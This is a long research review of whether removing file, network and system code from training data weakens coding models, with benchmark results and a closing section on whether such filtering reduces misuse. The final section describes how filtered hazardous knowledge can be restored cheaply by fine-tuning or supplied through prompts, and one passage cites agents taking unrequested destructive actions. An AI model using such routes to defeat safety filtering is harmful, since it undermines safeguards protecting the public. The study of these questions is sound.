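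Ding and colleagues therefore changed the prompt. They told the model to avoid "interaction with external resources (e.g. keyboard, file system, databases, network)", ran each solution, and let the model debug the ones that failed. The new prompt acts like an operation filter applied before the code is written. In one example, the scrap of real code came from a server test that checked that an ordinary user could start a container with Docker, a widely used container program, and that a system file listed this user in the right group. The model turned it into an exercise about counting the words, email addresses and digits in a text. Across the whole data set, the share of algorithms, mathematics and data science grew, while the share of databases, web programming and user interfaces shrank.

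Scores on ordinary coding tests did not fall. Ding and colleagues tested models on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises. A model trained on their 32,000 examples solved 70.1% of HumanEval, compared with 66.5% for a model trained on the 43,000 Python examples from OSS-Instruct and 67.1% for one trained on all 75,000 OSS-Instruct examples. On MBPP, the models trained on the two Python sets both solved 78.6%. Ding and colleagues called their set "just marginally better" and concluded that training only on code that runs does not necessarily make a model better at writing code from a description.

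These scores can't show a loss of system skills, because the exercises hardly ever use files or network connections. Ding and colleagues also made other changes, such as asking for a written plan before each solution, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the restriction. They also started from DeepSeekCoder, which had already been trained on a large amount of raw code. Fine-tuning it without file and network operations probably left its knowledge of them unpractised, which is a milder loss than never having learned them.

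### Adding practice in a terminal

The larger results come from the opposite experiment, in which researchers take a model that is poor at system work, train it on demonstrations, and measure how far it improves. Most use Terminal-Bench 2.0, which *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes as a set of 89 tasks written and checked by hand. The tasks cover system administration, software engineering, data science, security and other fields. Each comes with an instruction, a container to work in, tests that inspect the result, and a worked solution.

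The model works through a terminal, a text window for typing commands. A program called Terminus 2 shows it the latest output, and the model replies in a fixed format with an analysis, a plan and the keystrokes to send. It may use any command available in the container. An operation filter would flag nearly everything the model does in the terminal.

Pi and colleagues, at Nvidia, built about 490,000 demonstrations. Each one records, in order, the commands that another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, issued while attempting a task and the computer's output. Of these, 226,313 use existing problems that the team recast as terminal tasks, with 162,692 in mathematics, 31,960 in programming and 31,661 in bug repair. The other 264,207 use tasks that a language model wrote. It adapted some from existing problems, adding steps such as installing packages, reading input from one path and writing results to another.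 It made the rest by combining three to five basic skills from a list that included file handling, process management and network configuration.

They then fine-tuned three general-purpose Qwen3 models and called the results Nemotron-Terminal. The model with 8 billion weights rose from 2.5% to 13.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the one with 14 billion from 4.0% to 20.2%, and the one with 32 billion from 3.4% to 27.4%. In other words, the largest went from about 3 of the 89 tasks to about 24. The gains were uneven:

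| Kind of task | Number of tasks | 32-billion model before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 24 | 5.0% | 31.7% |
| System administration | 9 | 6.7% | 31.1% |
| Scientific computing | 7 | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Data processing | 4 | 5.0% | 50.0% |
| File operations | 4 | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Debugging | 3 | 0.0% | 33.3% |

The file operations row has only four tasks, too few to conclude that practice with files doesn't matter. The percentages fit five attempts at each task, so 5% would be a single success in 20 attempts. Tasks in the other rows also involve reading and writing files.

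Pi and colleagues trained the smallest model on separate parts of the data. The invented tasks that combined basic skills alone raised its score from 2.5% to 12.4%, almost the full gain. The tasks adapted from existing problems were nearly as numerous but raised it only to 6.2%, so the content of the demonstrations matters as well as their number. Yet the mathematics demonstrations, which could teach little about running a computer, raised the score to 5.4%.

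Part of the gain therefore probably comes from simply learning to work in a terminal, including the format of the replies. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) have stronger evidence of this in *Terminal-World*. They trained the same Qwen3 models on only 5,723 demonstrations, all of terminal work, and tested them partly on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, which the model had to solve through a terminal. The 32-billion-parameter model went from 60.0% to 93.3% on the 2024 contest, whose problems require no knowledge of log files or network ports. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) also supports this explanation. Its training data draws on more than ten programs like Terminus 2, because demonstrations from a single one transfer poorly to others.

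Pi and colleagues also tested filters, but these selected demonstrations by how they ended, not by the operations they contained. The smallest model scored 12.4% when trained on all 264,207 invented tasks, 6.7% when trained on only the 104,603 runs that DeepSeek-V3.2 had finished, and 5.1% when trained on only the 83,448 that passed their tests. The filtered sets were much smaller, which by itself would lower the score.

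Cheng and colleagues separated the effect of using fewer demonstrations from the effect of removing failed ones. Their smallest model scored 15.7% with all 5,723 demonstrations, 12.4% with about 2,300, and 10.1% with about 2,300 successful ones. They think failed runs help because they cover harder tasks and show how to recover from errors. The last two scores differ by only two tasks out of 89, but the 14-billion-parameter model showed the same gap.

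### Leaving out one kind of practice at a time

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteCoder-Terminal*, come closer to an experiment in removal. They made 11,255 demonstrations in ten domains, among them networking, system administration and build tools, with more than 720 different Linux commands. After training on all of them, a 32-billion model from the Qwen2.5-Coder family rose from 4.5% to 18.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights rose from 1.1% to 4.8%. (They also retested the largest Nemotron-Terminal model and got 21.4%, not 27.4%. They put the difference down to time limits: they had kept the standard ones, and other people's tests came close to the original score with limits 16 times as long.)

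Peng and colleagues then retrained the 4-billion-parameter model ten times, leaving out a different domain each time, and averaged its scores over three versions of Terminal-Bench. The model averaged 13.7% with the full data, 12.6% without system administration, 13.1% without networking and 13.3% without build tools. Its score fell most, to 11.2%, when games were left out.

This is weak evidence that practice in system work adds little, because the results are noisy and the domains overlap. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, the model did better without the system administration domain (7.9%) than with it (4.8%), which is unlikely to be a real benefit. Peng and colleagues tied every task's inputs and outputs to named files in a working folder, so even the games gave the model practice in handling files. Removing one domain left nine others full of shell commands, whereas an operation filter would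 have removed all ten.

A similar test with a larger model gave a clearer result. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) describes a training set of 10,000 demonstrations, with 1,000 from each of eight specialised domains, such as databases and the emulation of other computers, and 2,000 general ones. Removing any one specialised domain noticeably lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's scores on both Terminal-Bench 1.0 and 2.0. Each removal also cut the training data by a tenth, so having less data may explain some of the drop.

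Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how much effort one developer put into this kind of material for a model with 501 billion weights. The rules for cleaning Beam's code corpus target generated files, binary-like data, restrictive licences and similar problems, but not file, network or system operations. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, Reflection AI added a training stage that devoted 45% of its new data mixture to coding skills, including terminal use. For this stage, it rewrote forum threads with accepted answers as standalone questions and collected thousands of pages of documentation on commands and libraries. It also generated tasks that run in a real environment, and checked that each one failed when no action was taken and passed after the reference solution ran.

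Beam's reinforcement learning again included terminal tasks, spread over 182 domains. Reflection AI's account of this data doesn't compare Beam with a version trained without it, so the account is good evidence of what the developers thought a coding model needs, but not of how much the data helped.

### Why the gains do not measure the loss

Demonstrations of system work add 24 points, but leaving out system code wouldn't necessarily lower scores by about as much, because demonstrations and raw files teach different things. A demonstration contains a goal, a command, the computer's response and the next command, while a script on GitHub usually contains only the finished commands. A model could have seen millions of scripts and still do badly on Terminal-Bench because it had never had to react to an error message. The low starting scores of the Qwen3 models are consistent with this, since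 their pretraining presumably included plenty of shell code.

The loss could be smaller than the gains suggest. A filter that drops programs would normally leave manual pages, tutorials and forum answers in the corpus, and a model can learn a good deal about `os.remove` from these. Skills also carry over between kinds of work. Reflection AI used only mathematics, science and competitive programming for about a quarter of Beam's reinforcement learning, and Beam's software engineering scores held steady. Its score on a web-browsing test rose from 50.1 to 57.9 during a stretch of training with no search or browsing tasks.

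The loss could equally be larger. These projects all started from models that had very probably seen raw system code in pretraining, and the demonstrations may work only because of that. Cheng and colleagues took their 32-billion-parameter model from 4.5% to 31.5% with 5,723 demonstrations that used 1,939 different commands. That is too few examples to plausibly teach so many commands from nothing, so the model probably already knew most of them and learned to put them to use. If so, the same demonstrations would do much less for a model pretrained on filtered data, and the damage would be expensive to repair later.

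Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did vary the amount of raw text in *BashCoder-R1*, where they trained a 7-billion-parameter code model to write scripts in Bash, the most common shell language. They trained it first on about 810 million tokens of Bash and general text, then on 12,334 worked examples, and then with a round of reinforcement learning. The finished model fully succeeded on 90.0% of one-line commands and 73.2% of longer scripts. They also tested versions that left out parts of this training and report that every stage, including the raw text, was essential to the result.

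This is probably the best evidence that raw system code teaches something worked examples don't replace. But Yu and colleagues gave extra Bash to a model that had already been through general code training, so they measured the value of more shell text, not the effect of having none, which is still untested.

A filter might also leave a model with libraries it has barely seen in use. *Absolute Zero*, for example, bans `subprocess`. *Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs* (2026) tests models on code that must use unfamiliar codebases, and reports that general training data alone did little to help. General programming skill evidently isn't enough for a model to know what an unfamiliar function is called or which arguments it takes. Comparing filtered libraries to unfamiliar codebases exaggerates the problem for `subprocess`, which people write about constantly,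 but the comparison may be fair for an obscure library.

### The work at stake

Deployment scripts are the most exposed to an operation filter. It would remove practically all of them, because they copy a new version of a program to a server, stop the old version, start the new one and check that it runs. The Bash results suggest that losing these scripts would make a model worse at deployment. *DockSmith* (2026) provides some further evidence. It reports that adding demonstrations of building Docker containers to ordinary software-engineering data raised a model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by up to 3.4 points, or about three tasks, depending on the proportions of the mix.

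Build tools turn source code into a program that runs, by fetching the libraries it needs and compiling the parts in the right order. Using them mostly requires knowing specific facts, such as which package supplies a missing header file or which compiler version a project tolerates. A model can't work these out from algorithms. This argument rests on reasoning, however. In the only direct test of leaving build tools out, by Peng and colleagues, the average score fell by 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from noise.

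A model trained on filtered code might write a calculation perfectly but fail to load the data, a step that is easy to underrate because the code is short. The median function from earlier needs a list of numbers, which in practice are stored in a file, perhaps one with semicolons between columns, decimal commas and dashes for missing values. Cheng and colleagues also tested their 32-billion-parameter model on DABench, a set of data analysis problems, where its score rose from 44.5% to 83.5%, and on database queries, where it rose from 6.5% to 49.5%. Both tests ran in a terminal, so these gains also include whatever the model learned about working in one.

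For web clients, there is almost no evidence beyond the code itself. The weather function lacks several things a model would need to learn. It sets no time limit, so it can wait indefinitely for a server that never responds. It assumes the reply uses a particular text encoding, doesn't retry when the server is briefly overloaded, and can't supply a password or key to a service that requires one. Programmers learn to handle these problems from code that connects to real servers, and a model presumably does too. The networking tasks that Peng and colleagues left out are the nearest test, but they cover much more than fetching data from a web address.

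The most widespread loss would probably be in error handling. Code that works with files, networks or the operating system can fail because of something that happens while it runs, whereas a self-contained function's failures, such as dividing by zero, depend only on its inputs. Suppose another program deletes one of the old logs just after the log deletion function has listed the folder. When the function reaches that file, `os.remove` raises an error, the function stops, and every old log further down the list stays on the disk. A careful programmer would catch the error and continue with the next file, but without file code, the corpus would contain few examples of this for a model to learn from.

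A model trained on such code may still not learn to check for errors. Yu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary code model, for a script that updates a media application by fetching the new version, stopping the service, installing the update and restarting the service. They explicitly requested error handling. The script ran each step without checking whether the previous one had worked, so a failed download could have led it to restart the service on a half-updated program.

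## Would the usual coding tests show the loss?

The usual coding tests would probably not show the loss, because they contain few file, network or system operations, and some exclude them deliberately. A model that had never seen such code could match an ordinary model on these tests and still do much worse on Terminal-Bench.

If a share *p* of a test's tasks need the missing skill, and success on those tasks drops by *d* percentage points, the overall score drops by *p* × *d* points. For example, if one task in ten involves files and success on those tasks falls from 60% to 30%, the overall score falls by only 3 points. If the test's builders removed all such tasks, the score doesn't fall at all.

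Test builders often remove file, network and system tasks because they want the same output on every run, which is also why builders of training data remove them. The test then has the same gaps as the training data, so its score can't show how well a model handles those tasks.

A test can be narrow even without a deliberate rule. In *PythonSaga* (2024), five annotators sorted the problems in HumanEval and MBPP by programming concept. Five basic concepts, such as mathematics and simple data structures, made up 72.1% of HumanEval and 77.3% of MBPP, and 14 concepts did not appear at all.

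### A test without imports or side effects

*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can work out what a program does without running it. Each of its 800 problems is a Python function of 3 to 13 lines. In output prediction, the model sees the function and an input and must give the return value. In input prediction, it sees the function and the return value and must find an input that produces it.

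Code Llama, a code model from Meta, wrote the functions. Each prompt named one of 69 built-in methods for handling strings, lists or dictionaries (tables of keys and values) and asked for a function that used it. Gu and colleagues started with 102,000 candidates and kept problems that a good programmer could solve in a minute or so without writing anything down. The functions had to be deterministic, with no imports or side effects.

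Their imports alone would disqualify the log deletion and weather functions. Even the median function would probably qualify only if its input list had an odd length, because Gu and colleagues also ruled out division that can produce fractions.

These rules suit a test of step-by-step reasoning, but they prevent it from detecting a loss of system skills. Tang and colleagues, for example, compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model with versions fine-tuned on data from two projects described earlier: SEMCODER, whose exercises avoid outside resources, and CODEI/O, which strips out file handling. The original model predicted 61.0% of CRUXEval's outputs correctly, the SEMCODER version 66.7% and the CODEI/O version 62.5%. These scores would have been the same even if fine-tuning had damaged the models' skill with files.

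Tang and colleagues also ran the three models on the full BigCodeBench, which includes tasks that read and write files. The original scored 41.0%, the SEMCODER version 42.3% and the CODEI/O version 40.5%. Fine-tuning on this data therefore probably did little harm to the model's existing skills, although performance on the file tasks could have dropped without much change in the overall score.

A high CRUXEval score is also weak evidence of practical ability. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with Meta's Code World Model. Adding records of Python programs running to the model's training data raised its score on CRUXEval's output prediction task from 44.6% to 73.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, where models repair bugs in real projects, its score after fine-tuning was 18.4% with the records and 18.6%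 without them.

### A test with libraries but not files

Tang and colleagues' training data consists mostly of programs that use strings, lists and other built-in types. To see whether the training also helped with code that calls libraries, they built the 241-case test mentioned earlier from BigCodeBench. BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks according to *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), so they kept about 21%.

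Two requirements removed the other 899 tasks. The task description had to contain an example from which Tang and colleagues could extract an input and its printed output, and the task and its solution had to pass the keyword search for randomness and file access. Tang and colleagues don't say how many tasks each requirement removed, so the fall from 1,140 to 241 doesn't measure how common file operations are in BigCodeBench.

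Their broad keyword list covers `open`, `os.path`, temporary files, zip archives, pandas functions such as `read_csv`, and SQLite databases. It doesn't include any network library or `subprocess`, so a few tasks of those kinds may have passed the filter. The log deletion function would fail both requirements, since it matches several keywords and prints nothing for a model to predict.

The scores show how much the choice of test matters:

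| Model | CRUXEval outputs | Library test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion weights | 61.0% | 56.0% |
| The same model after Tang and colleagues' training | 85.6% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion weights | 78.2% | 70.4% |

The training added 24.6 points on CRUXEval, whose short string and list functions resemble the training data, but only 8.7 points on the library test. The small model overtook the large one on CRUXEval but not on the library test. The improvement does carry over to code with libraries, as Tang and colleagues conclude, but it is about two thirds smaller there. Code that works with files is even further from the training data, and the library test can't show whether any of the improvement would remain for such code.

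### Tests built from real projects

*Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2025) draws 1,200 problems from CRUXEval, three similar collections and real Python projects. Real code often calls other functions in the same project, uses outside libraries and handles custom types (data structures the programmers defined themselves). CRUXEval's problems never use outside libraries and almost never do the other two.

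Liu and colleagues rated each problem on nine measures of complexity, including branches, nesting and library calls. They put a problem in the harder group if it rated high on at least six measures and in the easier group if it rated low on at least six. No problem from CRUXEval or the similar collections was in the harder group.

Two versions each of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5-mini and the Code World Model attempted 500 of the problems. One version of each model had less reasoning or less training than the other. On average, the ten versions predicted 72.3% of outputs in the easier group and 36.1% in the harder group. For inputs, the averages were 65.6% in the easier group and 28.2% in the harder group. Gemini 3 Pro did best on outputs, with 78.4% in the easier group and 44.4% in the harder group.

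For this test, Liu and colleagues first gathered 8,603 methods (functions that belong to a class) from real projects. However, they then dropped those that took no arguments or had no return statement, which left 4,779. Like Shao and colleagues' requirement of a return value, this rule excludes the log deletion function and much other system code.

Roy, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeSense*, drew on 744 projects in Python, C and Java. They ran the projects' programs and recorded the values of variables, then asked models to predict results for whole functions, short blocks and single statements. They tested 14 models, among them Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and several smaller open models. For three open models, they compared output prediction on CRUXEval with output prediction on their own test:

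| Model | CRUXEval | CodeSense |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 75% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 50% | 30% |

Newer models would probably score higher on both tests.

### Why the scores fell

Real code differs from CRUXEval in several ways at once, and neither study isolated side effects, so these drops don't establish that models struggle with side effects. None of the nine measures Liu and colleagues used counts file or network operations.

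Models find long runs hard to predict even when a program doesn't interact with anything outside itself. Chen and colleagues collected 400 cases from deterministic programs, mostly solutions to programming contests, and gave each program a short and a long input. The best model they tested, GPT-5.6 Sol with a high reasoning setting, correctly predicted 93.0% of final outputs for the short inputs and 77.0% for the long ones. It got 65.5% right when asked for the values of variables partway through a loop. The code was the same for both inputs, but a longer input can also change which branches run and how large the numbers get.

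Custom types explain part of the drop too. Liu and colleagues normally gave the models an outline of the answer's structure, with blanks for the values. Without this outline, the average output score of the five stronger versions fell from 39.0% to 23.6% in the harder group, but only from 74.5% to 72.2% in the easier group. Custom types can't explain the whole drop, because Roy and colleagues used only simpler values, such as numbers, strings and lists, and still found large drops.

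Models also have difficulty with library calls. When Roy and colleagues asked models for the result of a single statement, function calls were among the hardest, including calls to `os`, `sys` and `math`. In one experiment, the best open model got 20.6% of 248 calls right, and adding the functions' definitions to the prompt raised this only to 22.6%. Roy and colleagues concluded that the models' main problem was working through the code, not a lack of knowledge about the library.

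For some calls to `os`, the reason may be simpler. The prompt gave the code and the argument values, but the result of `os.listdir(folder)` also depends on what is in the folder. If the test included calls like this, training on file code could not have supplied the answer.

These studies show that CRUXEval overstates how well models read code. They don't show how much of the overstatement comes from side effects, or whether training on more system code would reduce it.

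### A test that could detect the loss

To detect the loss, a test has to let programs change something and then check what changed. For log deletion, the model would write the function from a description, and the test would run it on a folder prepared like this:

| Item in the folder | Last changed | After a correct run | Mistake it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a.log` | 40 days ago | Gone | Doing nothing |
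| `b.log` | 2 days ago | Still there | Comparing the dates the wrong way round |
| `notes.txt` | 40 days ago | Still there | Ignoring the file type |
| `archive.log`, a folder | 40 days ago | Still there | Treating a folder as a file |

The example function would fail on the last item, because `os.remove` can't delete a folder. The error would stop the function early, just as a missing file would. A model trained on plenty of file code might be more likely to write a check for this.

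*FACET* (2026), which describes a way to generate terminal tasks, has two useful rules for such a test. The checker must reject the untouched starting state, and a reference solution must pass in a clean container. Under the first rule, the folder needs at least one old log, or a program that did nothing would pass. *FACET* also recommends ignoring timestamps unless they are part of the task. This task depends on them, so the test has to set each file's age relative to the time of the run.

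Every attempt needs a fresh copy of the folder. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) tested 1,260 generated programs for jobs such as copying files and installing software. It ran them on virtual machines (simulated computers) and restored the machines from a saved state after each run. *Evaluating LLM-Based 0-to-1 Software Generation in End-to-End CLI Tool Scenarios* (2026) scores file changes separately from printed output. Without a score for file changes, log deletion would be hard to grade, because a correct run prints nothing.

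Checking only the final state can miss dangerous behaviour. A program could copy the recent logs elsewhere, delete the entire folder and put the copies back. The right files would be there at the end, but a crash halfway through could lose them.

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well models use software tools, includes a simulated file system. In its longer conversations, it compares the final state with the correct one but does not penalize unnecessary steps. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, replayed recorded runs one call at a time and looked for destructive actions that the user had not requested, such as deleting files or sending messages. Counting these actions as failures lowered the leading model's score by 14.5 points. A log deletion test could similarly use Python's audit events to record each file the program removed.

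The test would also need a comparison task to separate file skills from general reasoning. This could be the version without side effects described earlier, which takes a list of files and returns the names to delete. Suppose an ordinary model solved 90% of these list tasks and 80% of the matching folder tasks, while a model trained on filtered code solved 90% and 55%. Since both models did equally well on the lists, the 25-point difference on the folders would suggest that the missing system code was the cause.

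One pair of tasks would not be enough. Gu and colleagues estimated that, with 800 problems, the choice of problems shifts a model's score by about 1.5 points. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, so with 100 it would be about 4 points. A hundred folder tasks could reveal a 25-point loss, but detecting a loss of a few points would take many more.

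## Does removing material from training make a model less able to do harm?

Experiments in biology and medicine clearly show that a model trained without material on a dangerous subject is worse at that subject. They also show that anyone who has the model's weights and suitable data can undo much of the loss with further training, in two cases for less than 100 dollars. These experiments all removed material by topic. Nobody appears to have tested whether removing ordinary file, network and system code makes a model less dangerous, and there is reason to expect little benefit, because harmful and harmless programs use the same operations.

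### A backup tool and ransomware

A backup tool reads each file in a folder, encrypts the contents so that a thief cannot read them, and writes the encrypted copy to another disk or a server. Later it deletes old copies to save space. Ransomware, which locks people's files and demands payment to unlock them, also goes through folders, encrypts the files it reads, writes the results and deletes files, usually the originals. The two programs make many of the same system calls, so an operation filter drops both.

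Ransomware is harmful because the owner of the files never agreed to the encryption and does not have the key. The line of code that encrypts a file doesn't show either of these facts. Other parts of the program, such as a ransom note, may reveal that it is ransomware, but an operation filter doesn't check for ransom notes. Network code has the same problem. The weather function could fetch an attacker's instructions instead of a forecast if given a different address.

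Attack instructions can use ordinary programming words. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) published a keyword list for separating hands-on attack instructions from general or defensive discussion in a collection of cybersecurity texts. The keywords for hands-on material include the names of attack tools, but also `printf`, which prints text, `malloc`, which reserves memory, and `syscall`. These words are useful clues in a collection that is already about attacks, but in a general code corpus they would mostly pick out ordinary C programs. Rathi and Radford (2026) similarly point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that the word "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security, depending on the words around it.

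Security material is hard to filter, even when the filter takes context into account. When Lee and colleagues adapted their method from biology to cybersecurity, they added 4,173 documents of security material that they treated as harmless. Their reason was that harmless and hazardous knowledge are closer together in security than in biology, so a model would otherwise refuse too many legitimate questions. They did not measure this closeness in security, but in biology they found that 43% of ordinary virology questions fell inside the region of the model's internal representations that held 90% of the hazardous questions. If the overlap is greater in security, any boundary a builder sets will exclude a lot of useful material.

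### Would attackers miss the building blocks?

Attackers need file operations too, so one could argue that removing them from the training data would still slow attackers down. A model that cannot write code to open or overwrite files cannot write working ransomware. Governments restrict the sale of some fertilisers for a similar reason. Nearly all the buyers are farmers, but a few people have used fertiliser to make bombs.

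Every programming manual covers file operations, so filtering them out of training data restricts an attacker less than restricting fertiliser does a bomb maker, who has few other sources. The filter can add no more work for an attacker than the easiest way around it requires. The attacker could paste documentation into the prompt, train the model further on system code, switch to another model, or write the missing lines by hand. The model's general programming skill may also let it produce some of the filtered operations.

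File-handling code is rarely the hard part of an attack. Finding an unknown flaw in someone else's software is much harder.

How much a filter hinders an attacker is therefore an empirical question. Researchers have measured the effect of several of these workarounds, but almost always for scientific knowledge rather than code.

### The nearest experiment on code

In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) come closest to a controlled test on code. They took 113,811 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of functions and their descriptions, and checked each one with Bandit. This static analysis tool searches the syntax tree for common security mistakes, such as passwords written into the code, outdated encryption and web requests without a time limit. It flagged 6,965 functions, or about 6%. Xia and Alalfi then fine-tuned one copy of CodeT5, a code model, on all the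 functions and another on the 106,846 that Bandit did not flag.

Both models received descriptions of five functions in which programmers often make security mistakes. For three of them (encrypting a text, running a shell command and evaluating an expression), both models wrote code too broken to judge. Both wrote safe code for loading data from a file. They differed only in how they looked up a user in a database. The model trained on everything put the user name directly into the query, which lets an attacker insert their own commands. The model trained on the filtered functions used placeholders, which prevent this. Both database functions needed corrections before they would run.

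Xia and Alalfi rightly call their evidence weak, since the models differed on only one of five prompts. They submitted each prompt three times, but each model gave the same answer every time. CodeT5 had also completed its original training before the experiment, so the filter affected only what it learned afterwards.

The experiment also measures accidental flaws, not misuse. A model that makes fewer security mistakes is no less useful to an attacker. Ransomware with modern encryption and no careless errors could pass Bandit's checks, and a model trained on tidier code might write better ransomware. But the `requests` version of the weather function would probably fail those checks because it sets no time limit.

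### Leaving out hazardous science

The evidence on misuse comes from experiments that removed dangerous scientific knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They wanted to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and tested for that knowledge with questions on related topics that are harmless enough to publish.

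They used a blocklist of terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 relevant papers, and treated any document containing at least two of these terms as suspicious. Their stricter filter dropped all suspicious documents, about 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for a final, more specialised phase. For a milder version, they ran a small classifier on the suspicious documents in the final phase. It cleared nearly half of them, which suggests how much harmless text a word list alone can remove, even when the list targets a narrow subject.

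With either filter, the models did no better than chance on the hazardous questions in a test that had them rate each possible answer separately. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading did not noticeably fall, but none of these general tests involved programming.

The usual multiple-choice test was easy to game. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. Otherwise, a filtered model could have appeared to know answers it had only guessed.

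The filtered models could still use hazardous text supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. An attacker who has the right document, or who connects the model to a search engine, can therefore get around much of the filter without training the model further.

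Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and kept the amount of training data equal by drawing the filtered set from a larger pool. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's lead over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 points). The model's ability to predict code did not drop significantly.

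The Anthropic team also found that a filter can do well in tests and still fail in training. Their most accurate classifier on artificial test documents was a large model given written instructions. When they added it as a second check after a smaller classifier, the combined filter slightly raised the hazardous score instead of lowering it. They think the artificial documents may have differed too much from real training data. Builders of operation filters have the same problem, because they can't tell from the number of programs a filter catches what a model will learn from the rest.

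### Hiding single words

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens, because dropping a whole document over a few sentences wastes the rest of it. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the researchers either did not train the model to predict those tokens or replaced them with a blank marker. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

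The largest model trained with blanked-out tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With filtering by document, the largest model matched an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the computing power. For both kinds of filtering, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance.

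Even small amounts of missed material can matter, though. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents. When they deliberately added errors to their classifier's labels, even a slight increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could make up for a poor classifier by removing more text, but this weakened the model's other abilities to some extent. An operation filter that misses `pandas.read_csv` would likewise leave file operations in the training data, and these would probably be far more frequent than the stray French phrases.

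In code, a token filter could hide `os.remove(path)` and keep the rest of the log deletion function, so the model would still learn how to compare dates and check file endings. This would waste less code than dropping the whole function, but nobody seems to have tried it.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) included code among the material they removed. They tested a network with detachable parts, each trained on one subject, and trained filtered models for comparison. Their main data combined web text, scientific papers and code from *The Stack*, but excluded Lisp, a family of programming languages that is rare in public code. They used Lisp to represent a specialised or private codebase. It was one of four subjects they could add or leave out, along with virology, nuclear physics and cybersecurity papers, at about 40 million tokens each.

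Across models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, Roland and colleagues found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed material and stayed small on the rest. This agrees with Rathi and Radford and makes it more likely that filtering by subject can also work for technical material. But Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, and a model that predicts cybersecurity papers badly may still write a working attack.

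They also ran a smaller experiment with children's stories, leaving out all stories on certain topics. On stories about a deadline, one of the omitted topics, the filtered model predicted the text as well as the unfiltered model had after 65% of its training. Most of what a model needs to predict such a story is also in other stories. Similarly, much of what a programmer needs for system code, such as loops, conditions and text handling, is also in code without side effects.

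### How much it costs to restore the ability

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further on the missing material. Existing safeguards, which developers add after the main training, tend to fail within a few hundred steps of such training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of relevant biology papers to try to restore the missing knowledge, and found them more than ten times as resistant as models with the best of these safeguards. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid the other safeguards.

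Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than 100 dollars of computing time, assuming the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues thought data would be the larger obstacle. Their attack used papers from a project whose data and tests had cost more than 200,000 dollars to make, and genuinely dangerous data might be even harder to assemble.

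Maiwald and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions, trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights to predict protein sequences, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at several tasks with viral proteins, and this effect grew with model size. It hardly affected most of their work on other proteins.

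They then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins until these models matched the unfiltered ones. The most expensive case took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations), which they estimate would cost 47 to 79 dollars. Suitable sequences are mostly public, so an attacker would pay little for data.

Maiwald and colleagues recovered part of the lost ability by fine-tuning the filtered 3-billion-weight model to predict the effects of mutations, using only examples from non-viral proteins. This closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model on viral proteins. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one remained behind, but an attacker only needs a model that is good enough.

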